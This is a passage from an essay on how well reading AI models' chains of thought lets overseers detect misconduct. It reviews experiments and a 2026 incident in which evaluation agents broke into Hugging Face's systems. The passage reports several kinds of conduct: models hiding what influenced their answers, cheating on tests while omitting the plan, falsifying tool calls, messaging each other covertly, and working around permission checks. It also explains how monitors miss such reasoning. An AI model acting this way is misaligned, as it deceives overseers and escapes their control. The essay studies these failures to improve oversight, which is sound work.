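| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

This order is fairly encouraging for an overseer looking mainly for misconduct, because the models most often acknowledged the hints that involved breaking rules. They least often acknowledged social pressure, which is probably more common in ordinary use.

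The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparisons. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that his judge accepted looser acknowledgements. Judging identical chains with a different procedure, which looked for key phrases before consulting a panel of models, raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent.

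It also matters which text the overseer can see. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains and in none of its answers.

The experiment detects only one way a chain can mislead. Davies and Bearman distinguish after-the-fact rationalisation, which hints can reveal, from two other possibilities. A model may need to write the chain but do a different computation from the one the words describe. Researchers can look for this by altering the chain and checking whether performance drops. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the chain without changing its apparent meaning should make the answers worse. No leading developer reports results from a full set of such tests. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful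 thinking, which show that it still occurs in the company's latest models, though less in the more powerful ones.

### Casual remarks and direct instructions

Attempts to influence a model can be less explicit than a line about a stolen answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) compared two ways of giving a model the same irrelevant detail. The user either mentioned it in passing, for example by remarking that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices, or told the model to act on it and hide that it had. A monitor based on GPT-5 then looked for the influence in the chains of thought. The table gives the share of changed decisions in which the monitor found the influence, averaged over seven reasoning models.

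| Task | Passing remark | Instruction to act and conceal | Passing remark, with a prompt to ignore side issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 16% | 62% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% | 25% |
| Choice of programming library | 93% | 94% | 57% |

The order to conceal made the influence easier to find in two of these tasks, because the models kept referring to the order in their chains. In a fourth task, the models saw worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern of position. The pattern changed 10 to 34 per cent of their answers, but for six of the seven models the monitor found it in only 5 per cent of those cases. (It did so in 75 per cent for the seventh, Grok 3 Mini.)

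The last column of the table is the most worrying for developers. A sensible instruction to focus on price, timing and convenience hardly changed how often a stray remark about an airline altered the choice, but it nearly eliminated mentions of the remark in the written reasoning. A developer who tests for bias by reading that reasoning could wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked.

These results probably overstate the problem for some models and understate it for others. The monitor saw only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, which may have left out a passing reference. But Duzan and Stickland told the monitor exactly which detail to look for, which a real overseer seldom knows.

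### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain of thought should not be called unfaithful just because it omits a hint. They say a model's computation is spread over many parts of the network at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. A chain can therefore be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

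They tested this by sampling more chains. If the hint affects the reasoning every time but the model only sometimes writes it down, more samples should eventually include a chain that mentions it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two small models. When the hint was in the question's metadata, or consisted of black squares marking an answer, extra samples made little difference for any of the three.

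The 90 per cent figure is possible even if each chain rarely mentions the hint. If each chain had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89 per cent of the time. Repeated sampling could help an overseer find influences, but someone who reads only the chain behind an answer would still usually miss them.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect travels through the chain, using only chains that don't mention it. Write P(q, c) for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question q after chain c. Let q and c be the original question and chain, and q′ and c′ the question with the hint and the chain the model wrote for it. Then

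direct effect = P(q′, c) − P(q, c)

indirect effect = P(q, c′) − P(q, c).

The indirect effect measures how a chain written under the hint's influence changes the model's answer after the hint is removed. With the professor hint, it was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. So these chains influenced the answers and were not just added after the model had chosen. However, the model used to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava reran some of their other comparisons on chains without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, which makes the judge's errors less of a concern.

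They are right that omission and falsehood are different faults, and that a reader can still learn a lot from a chain that omits something. But the result about indirect effects isn't reassuring to someone who relies on reading the chain. It means that a hint can slant the written argument, which can then change the answer, so the reader may see a case for option B without learning that the hint prompted it.

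### Four levels of necessity

Emmons and colleagues' objection about rationalisation applies to the hint experiments so far, because picking a hinted answer takes no reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Lennart Bürger and colleagues at Fraunhofer HHI tested whether models still leave out what influenced their answers when they need the chain of thought. They study monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can read. Here the property is whether a particular fact in the question influenced the answer.

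A model may need its chain of thought for the task but not for the fact in question, so they define four levels of necessity. Each level also meets the conditions of the levels below it. In the examples, a model diagnoses a patient and a monitor checks whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

| Level | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, so the model may not need the chain at all | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once |
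| 1 | The model needs the chain to reach the answer | It has to convert laboratory values into other units, and can then take age into account in one step |
| 2 | The model can't process the property separately from the chain | Age slightly biases many steps of the necessary reasoning |
| 3.m | Processing the property takes at least m forward passes in a row that are mainly about it | The model has to work on the question of age for m tokens |

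The same scheme applies to misconduct. A programming agent that needs a chain of thought for its task, but cheats by simply writing the expected test results into the program, is at level 1. A cheat that itself required long planning would reach level 3.m. Bürger and colleagues think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues very likely reached that level too, which would explain why those models revealed their misconduct.

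### Scoring unmentioned influences

To find out what influences an answer, Bürger and colleagues compare how often a model gives it under different conditions. They write p11 for the probability of the target answer when the fact is in the question and the model writes a chain, p01 for the probability when they remove the fact but the model still writes a chain, and p10 for the probability when the fact is there but the model has to answer at once. The total effect of the fact is

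p11 − p01.

Dividing by p11 gives the smallest share of the target answers that the fact must have influenced:

R = (p11 − p01) / p11.

A judge model then reads the chains that ended in the target answer and determines the articulation rate, which is the share that actually use the fact in their reasoning. Restating it at the beginning, as models often do with every detail of a case, doesn't count. The score is

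min(1, articulation rate / R).

A score below 1 means that the chains mention the influence less often than it must have occurred. Guan and colleagues had already proposed this score for answers in general, and Wang and colleagues made the same adjustment in their tests of looped models. Bürger and colleagues add a version for level 1 that counts a case only if p10 is under 1 per cent, which makes it very unlikely that the model had settled on the answer before writing the chain.

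Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50 per cent of its runs when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 30 per cent when it doesn't. Of the chains behind its correct answers, 5 per cent use the patient's sex. The total effect is 0.20 and R is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40, so the score is 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. In 1,000 runs with the patient's sex on record, sex must have influenced at least 200 of the 500 correct answers, but only 25 of their chains use it. Without a chain, the model succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time. Since this rate, p10, is under 1 per cent, the case counts at level 1.

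R is a lower bound on the true share. For example, if a laboratory value leads the model to the right diagnosis in every case, but the model would still get half the cases right from other evidence without it, R is 0.5 even though the model relied on the value every time.

Two precautions keep chance from producing false failures. The first is to score a case only if the total effect is more than 8 percentage points, because dividing by a very small effect would give unstable scores. The second is to use separate batches of 1,000 chains to decide whether an effect is large enough and to calculate the score. Effects exaggerated by chance are more likely to pass the threshold, and reusing the same chains would carry that exaggeration into the score.

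Using so many chains also solves the hint experiment's problem of answers changing by chance. Bürger and colleagues explain that deterministic sampling does not solve it, because any change to a question can alter an early word and send the rest of the chain in a different direction. The answer may then change even if the fact was irrelevant. However, their results describe a model's chains on average, so they can't show that any particular chain concealed an influence.

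### Patient sex in a hard diagnosis

The experiments used three classification tasks that are hard for models without a chain of thought. In the thyroid task, the model chose among 10 conditions using 22 facts about a patient. In another medical task, it chose among 48 diseases after reading an interview transcript. In the third, it guessed an Olympic athlete's sport from eight facts, such as height, country and host city. A set of ordinary questions with hints provided a comparison.

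The clearest failures came from Qwen3-8B on the thyroid task. Patient sex influenced at least 19 per cent of its correct answers at level 1, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone that doctors also prescribe) influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains almost never used either fact, so both scores were close to zero. These percentages are averages over only the patients for whom the fact had a large enough effect to count, so the share across all patients could be lower.

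Sex and age also went largely unmentioned in the second medical task. Two other results, for a family history of anaemia and for the host city of the Games, were below 1 but not statistically significant. Bürger and colleagues report failures in all four models they tested: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and two of Google's Gemma 4 models, the larger with 31 billion parameters.

With ordinary hints, no Qwen3-8B case reached level 1, as expected when a model can copy the hinted answer immediately. But Qwen3-4B and the smaller Gemma 4 model sometimes gave the hinted answer only after writing a chain, and those chains still tended not to mention the hint. Rationalisation may therefore not explain all of the earlier failures.

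Rationalisation is also a poor explanation of the thyroid results, but the model might have needed the chain only for the rest of the diagnosis and added the influence of the patient's sex at the end. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took chains that Qwen3-8B had written without knowing the sex and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They put the patient's sex into the question at that point, kept the chain as it was, and asked for an immediate answer. If the model could add the influence of sex at the end, this should have had about as much effect as including the sex from the beginning. It had about 7 per cent of that effect, and the equivalent figure for the thyroxine entry was 14 per cent. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the chain, which puts these failures at level 2.

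Nobody knows how the patient's sex influenced the answer. It may have affected many small judgements, or the model may have used it without saying so, for example by applying the normal laboratory range for women to a female patient. The model might even have reasoned about sex internally and written about something else.

### How much should a chain mention?

Bürger and colleagues accept part of Zaman and Srivastava's argument. They call a monitorable chain an "abstraction" that has to give the key factors behind an answer but can't list everything, because a full account would mean copying out the whole computation. Since it is difficult to say which factors are key, they assume that any fact with a systematic and reasonably large effect is key, and they use the threshold of 8 percentage points to make this assumption plausible. They admit that a fact could pass the threshold by repeatedly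 tipping close decisions without ever being central.

Whether omitting patient sex is a serious fault depends on what the overseer wants to know. A doctor who reads a hormone level against the range for women might not write that down, and a colleague would hardly call the notes misleading. But a hospital that wants to know whether a model diagnoses men and women differently would learn nothing from these chains and would have to run the experiment. The same goes for any influence that seems too minor or obvious to mention in one case but matters across thousands.

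A model could get a perfect score by claiming in every chain that every fact was important, because the method can't identify facts that had no influence. The tasks are also harmless stand-ins for misconduct. Computing costs limited the researchers to fairly small open models, and larger models may mention more of what influences them, or may need to mention less.

Bürger and colleagues expect chains to become monitorable at level 3.m if m is large enough. They make exceptions for models trained against a monitor, models with strong control over what they write in the chain, and reasoning that people can't read. GPT-6 Astra may already fall under the second exception, given how well it followed instructions about the content of its chains. Even without such control, a model can need many tokens to work something out and not write about it in them.

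Duzan and Stickland's results bear on this expectation. They replaced remarks such as "airline A broke labour laws" with facts about parent companies and contractors scattered through the prompt. The model had to connect these facts before the implied remark could influence it, and the researchers confirmed that models could do so reliably only with a chain of thought. On everyday choices, the change raised the share of influenced decisions that the monitor caught from 12 to 51 per cent. The share rose from 6 to 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31 to 33 per cent for Grok 3 Mini.

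Requiring several steps of reasoning helped a great deal, though the monitor still missed about half of the cases. This may be partly because a model can trace the connections in its chain of thought and then give other reasons for its choice. Six links were enough to make most models need a chain of thought, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could manage without one until there were 15. If that continues, the number of links (m) required for monitoring to work will keep rising as models improve.

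### Inputs to the overseer and inputs to a token

The thyroid experiment shows why an overseer can't treat the lines of a chain like the subanswers in the 2018 transcript. To keep the chain fixed when they inserted the patient's sex, Bürger and colleagues had to freeze both its words and the model's stored internal results for every token. If they had frozen only the words, the model would have recomputed those results while reading the new question, and the patient's sex could have affected all of them. Two chains with identical words can therefore pass different information to the answer. An unwritten influence can enter at any token, because the model has access to the whole question each time it writes one.

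In the 2018 transcript, the subanswers are H's actual inputs, and each comes from a copy of X that received only its subquestion. If H asks whether a hormone level is above the normal range without giving the patient's sex, the patient's sex can influence the reply only through the level itself. If the normal range differs between the sexes, H has to include the patient's sex in the subquestion to get a good answer, so it appears in the transcript.

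This protection is incomplete because H reads the original question, and the patient's sex might influence how H chooses subquestions or weighs the replies. A person might be influenced without noticing, and H' could learn the habit by imitation. But an overseer could test for this much more easily than in a chain, by keeping the subanswers fixed, changing only the patient's sex in the original question, and checking whether H' gives a different final answer. Any difference must come from how H' combines the subanswers. The overseer can also compare the subquestions directly to see whether H' asks different things about men and women.

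Multi-agent scaffolds with separate contexts offer some of the same protection. A worker may write a long chain that omits most of what influenced it, but its brief and the material it looks up limit what those influences can be. An overseer who doesn't want a patient's sex to affect one part of a diagnosis can leave it out of that worker's brief and withhold any tool that would let the worker find it. The lead agent still sees everything, and its chain may also omit what influenced it.

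## Checking whether an overseer can use the record

Even if a chain of thought is necessary and mentions what influenced the answer, it helps an overseer only if someone understands it in time to act. Models write far more than people can read, so in practice another model does most of the reading, and people see what it flags.

### One model reading another

A monitor is usually a language model that receives the task, another model's chain of thought and a question, such as whether that model tried to cheat. It replies with a verdict or a suspicion score, and a program alerts a person if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more innocent behaviour.

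Any measure of success therefore has to count both kinds of error. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025):

sensitivity × specificity.

Sensitivity is the share of misconduct that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor with 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its specificity is zero.

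This score doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, although the overseer's workload does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It reports that during internal use the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in rare cases, and launched subagents with permission checks switched off in very rare cases. Together these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. At that rate, a million completions would contain fewer than 100 cases. A monitor with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity would flag at most 90 of them, along with about 10,000 completions without misconduct, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real.

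*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) summarises the three ways Guan and colleagues test monitors. The examples in the table are illustrations, except for the impossible coding task.

| Evaluation | What the monitor looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Evidence that a change to the question or surroundings influenced the model | A hint changed the model's answer |
| Process | Evidence of a valid route to a correct answer | The chain contains the key step of a proof |
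| Outcome property | Evidence that the output has a certain property | The model cheated on an impossible coding task |

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a setup in which the monitor sees the chain and some context but not the final answer. The experiments with hints and patient records were interventions. Outcome-property evaluations are closer to what an overseer usually needs, because they test whether the monitor can tell what the model did, without requiring it to identify everything that led the model to do so. A chain that contains "these tests can't pass, so I'll write in the expected results" is useful to a monitor even if it omits half the reasons for that decision.

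### The gain over reading actions alone

A monitor's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the chain of thought helped it. Suppose a monitor that reads both the chain and the actions catches 95 per cent of sabotage attempts. The chain adds almost nothing if a monitor that reads only the actions catches 94 per cent with the same rate of false alarms, but it adds a great deal if that monitor catches only 60 per cent. Guan and colleagues therefore compare monitors that see only the chain, only the actions, or all messages.

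The comparison can also prevent misplaced confidence in the chain. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote no reasoning in some of its attacks on a decoy system, so the monitor that caught those attacks must have relied on the model's actions.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that earlier studies have often found a substantial gain from reading the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman point out that this gain can shrink either because the chain has become less informative or because monitors have become better at reading actions. They argue that in either case developers should reconsider how much priority to give to preserving the chain.

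But the two cases call for different responses. Suppose the chain once raised the overseer's detection rate from 60 to 95 per cent. If the chain now raises the rate only from 60 to 65, the overseer has lost most of that protection. If the chain raises it from 94 to 95, the overseer still detects as much as before. Developers should therefore publish both detection rates as well as the difference.

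A chain of thought can also reveal a plan before the model carries it out, whereas a monitor that sees only actions may have to wait for the first harmful one. A test that scores finished transcripts doesn't measure how early a warning comes. For an agent that can delete a database, an early warning could matter more than several percentage points of accuracy.

### Training pressure on the chain

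*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading the chain of thought was a good way to catch reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. When Baker and colleagues penalised chains that mentioned a plan to cheat, models learned to leave the plan out and continued to cheat.

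Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point, a chain of thought flagged by the monitor loses 1 point, and an honest attempt passes 30 per cent of the time. Honest attempts then earn 0.3 points on average, and cheating openly earns nothing. Cheating without writing about it earns the full point, so training reinforces it. The penalty also leaves the overseer worse off, because the monitor no longer detects the cheating it used to catch.

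Developers can apply this pressure by accident, as OpenAI did when it graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the grading probably did not substantially affect monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the accident would otherwise have added.

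Anwar and colleagues tested whether training could instead make chains more informative. Their method doesn't use a monitor.

1. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, each followed by an output.
2. The program calculates how likely the model would be to write each output after each of the chains.
3. It rewards a chain if its own output is more likely after that chain than after the others.

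With n chains, the reward is

ln P(output after its own chain) − ln (average of P(output after each of the n chains)),

divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward before the division is ln(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would tell nobody which output to expect.

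A model could also raise this reward by giving ordinary words private meanings. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given chain. They also cap the highest rewards so that training concentrates on the least informative chains. Training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor would miss.

One experiment started with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. Hidden tests identified programs that cheated.

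| Model | Cheated | Solved the task | Cheating that the monitor flagged | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Retrained without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Retrained with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

In 1,000 programs, the original model would cheat undetected about 850 times, and the model retrained with the penalty about 170 times. Most of this improvement came from less cheating. If the retrained model had cheated as often as before, about 540 cases would have escaped the monitor. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", where the model behaves as before but its chain of thought exposes its behaviour, from "replacement", where both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Both are welcome, but only revelation makes the remaining misconduct easier to find. The monitor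 still missed more than 60% of the retrained model's cheating.

In another experiment, they trained the larger model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains, which take less compute. Another model gave each chain two ratings from 0 to 4, one for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and one for how easy it was to follow, and they combined these into one score. They then applied their method to the model trained to write shorter chains.

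| Questions | Original score | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

So pressure to be brief can remove reasoning that a monitor would need, even if nobody penalises the content of the chain. But the losses were small, and the recovery on AIME was modest. The ratings also measure how complete and readable a chain seemed to a model, not whether a monitor could catch misconduct by reading it. Stronger evidence comes from models whose chains had not been degraded. The method improved monitors' predictions of these models' unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. On GPQA, the method didn't noticeably increase the model's control over its chain once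 the researchers had accounted for length.

### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and one from Redwood Research to study the records at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought.

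With both sets of records, the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow assignments as agents passed them on. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated when individual actions happened and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

The chains of thought also helped explain why the agents acted as they did. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The chains showed that agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, and that some recognised the attack was outside their task before joining the attack. The commands and stolen files alone could have fitted several other explanations.

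OpenAI also ran monitors over the chains of thought from an earlier training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

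The records were incomplete. METR took 100 random messages, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7 per cent of transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so the recorded command differed from the one that ran. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it noted that a sufficiently successful one might leave no trace. In the 2018 algorithm, by contrast, the copies of X could not alter the transcript.

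The bigger difficulty was reading all the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long. Even at an average of one million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need over 30 working years to read them. METR therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed trees of further agents. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis.

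Some of that analysis was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice the mistake for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

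GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. METR thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

Monitoring during the incident would have been easier, because a monitor would only have had to detect that something was wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Instead, OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July, when a security alert picked up unusual activity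 on OpenAI's own systems, eight days after the agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it comes from testing a monitor on an incident the company already understood. For its retrospective analysis, OpenAI had improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, a monitor built before the incident might have done worse. OpenAI also found that the automatic review system it uses for customers would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, so chain-of-thought monitoring may not have been the only way to get early warning.

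An alert helps only if someone understands it and responds. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule is practical only if there are few false alarms, so either the threshold for these alerts must be high or a second check must filter them first.

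### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge this kind of monitoring only from what developers publish or let them inspect. According to TNW (2026), *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers in 2025 to create standard evaluations and report the results, methods and limitations in their system cards. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write the paper.

Davies and Bearman examined what these three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They argue that monitoring depends on five conditions and propose one indicator for each. They gave all three companies the same ratings.

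| Condition | What developers should disclose | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a chain and needs it for complex reasoning | Raw chains and details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the chain | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| The chain reflects the actual computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes it | Partial |
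| The chain adds to what actions reveal | Results with actions only, the chain only, and both | Full |

A partial rating usually means a company covered only one area or method, gave summaries instead of raw data, or published its results in a research paper rather than a system card. Even for the fifth indicator, the companies use different tasks and measures, so readers can't tell which company's chains of thought are most useful to a monitor.

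Davies and Bearman deliberately omit from the list whether a monitor covers all the relevant activity, which was the problem in the Hugging Face incident. A developer could score perfectly on all five indicators with a monitor it hadn't switched on. Developers should therefore also disclose what share of training, evaluation and internal use they monitor, and how quickly someone responds to an alert.

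The companies' own assessments are fairly cautious. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection, which it regards as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Calling the evidence weak seems justified, because *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kinds of control and evaluation. For example, a model that can avoid a certain word in its reasoning may still reveal what it is doing.

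Google DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models. Davies and Bearman report that the company still considered the model's chain of thought legible, informative and free of spontaneous attempts to obscure it. At a given chain length, Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The company published results for monitors that saw only the actions, only the chain, or both. Its legibility score follows the format that Davies and Bearman propose.

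Anthropic released two more system cards in late September 2026. The Claude Opus 5.5 card again compares monitoring with and without access to the model's reasoning, and the Claude Sonnet 5.5 card includes results for monitors on adversarial tests.

Almost all these results come from the developers' own private tests. Outsiders need the raw chains to check them, but companies are reluctant to share these because competitors could train on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information. OpenAI showed METR raw chains but let it quote only 30 excerpts. Disclosure also doesn't oblige a company to act on a decline in monitorability. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after reporting that it was harder to monitor, and conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough.

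### Reading a log or taking part

In the 2018 algorithm, H has to use each subanswer, so a separate monitor doesn't need to read them. That should also keep X's answers in a form that H can understand. In a chain of thought, the model itself is the only reader whose understanding affects the result. Anwar and colleagues similarly say that training shapes the chain to help produce a high-reward output, and a monitor later uses it for a different purpose.

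Taking part also lets the overseer correct a doubtful subanswer before anything depends on it. A monitor can only raise an alarm, and under OpenAI's 30-minute rule an agent could keep working for half an hour afterward. A developer could narrow this gap by having a trusted model approve each important action in advance. That model would resemble H', though it would only accept or reject another model's plans.

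METR's investigators had to do something like amplification themselves to understand the log. They gave questions to agents, which split the reading among further agents and returned summaries for people to combine. This helped three people make sense of records they couldn't have read alone. But METR found that messages and pieces of reasoning were hard to interpret without extensive context, so the parts weren't "independently meaningful" in Ought's sense. The investigators spot-checked what they could and relied on subanswers they couldn't verify for the rest.
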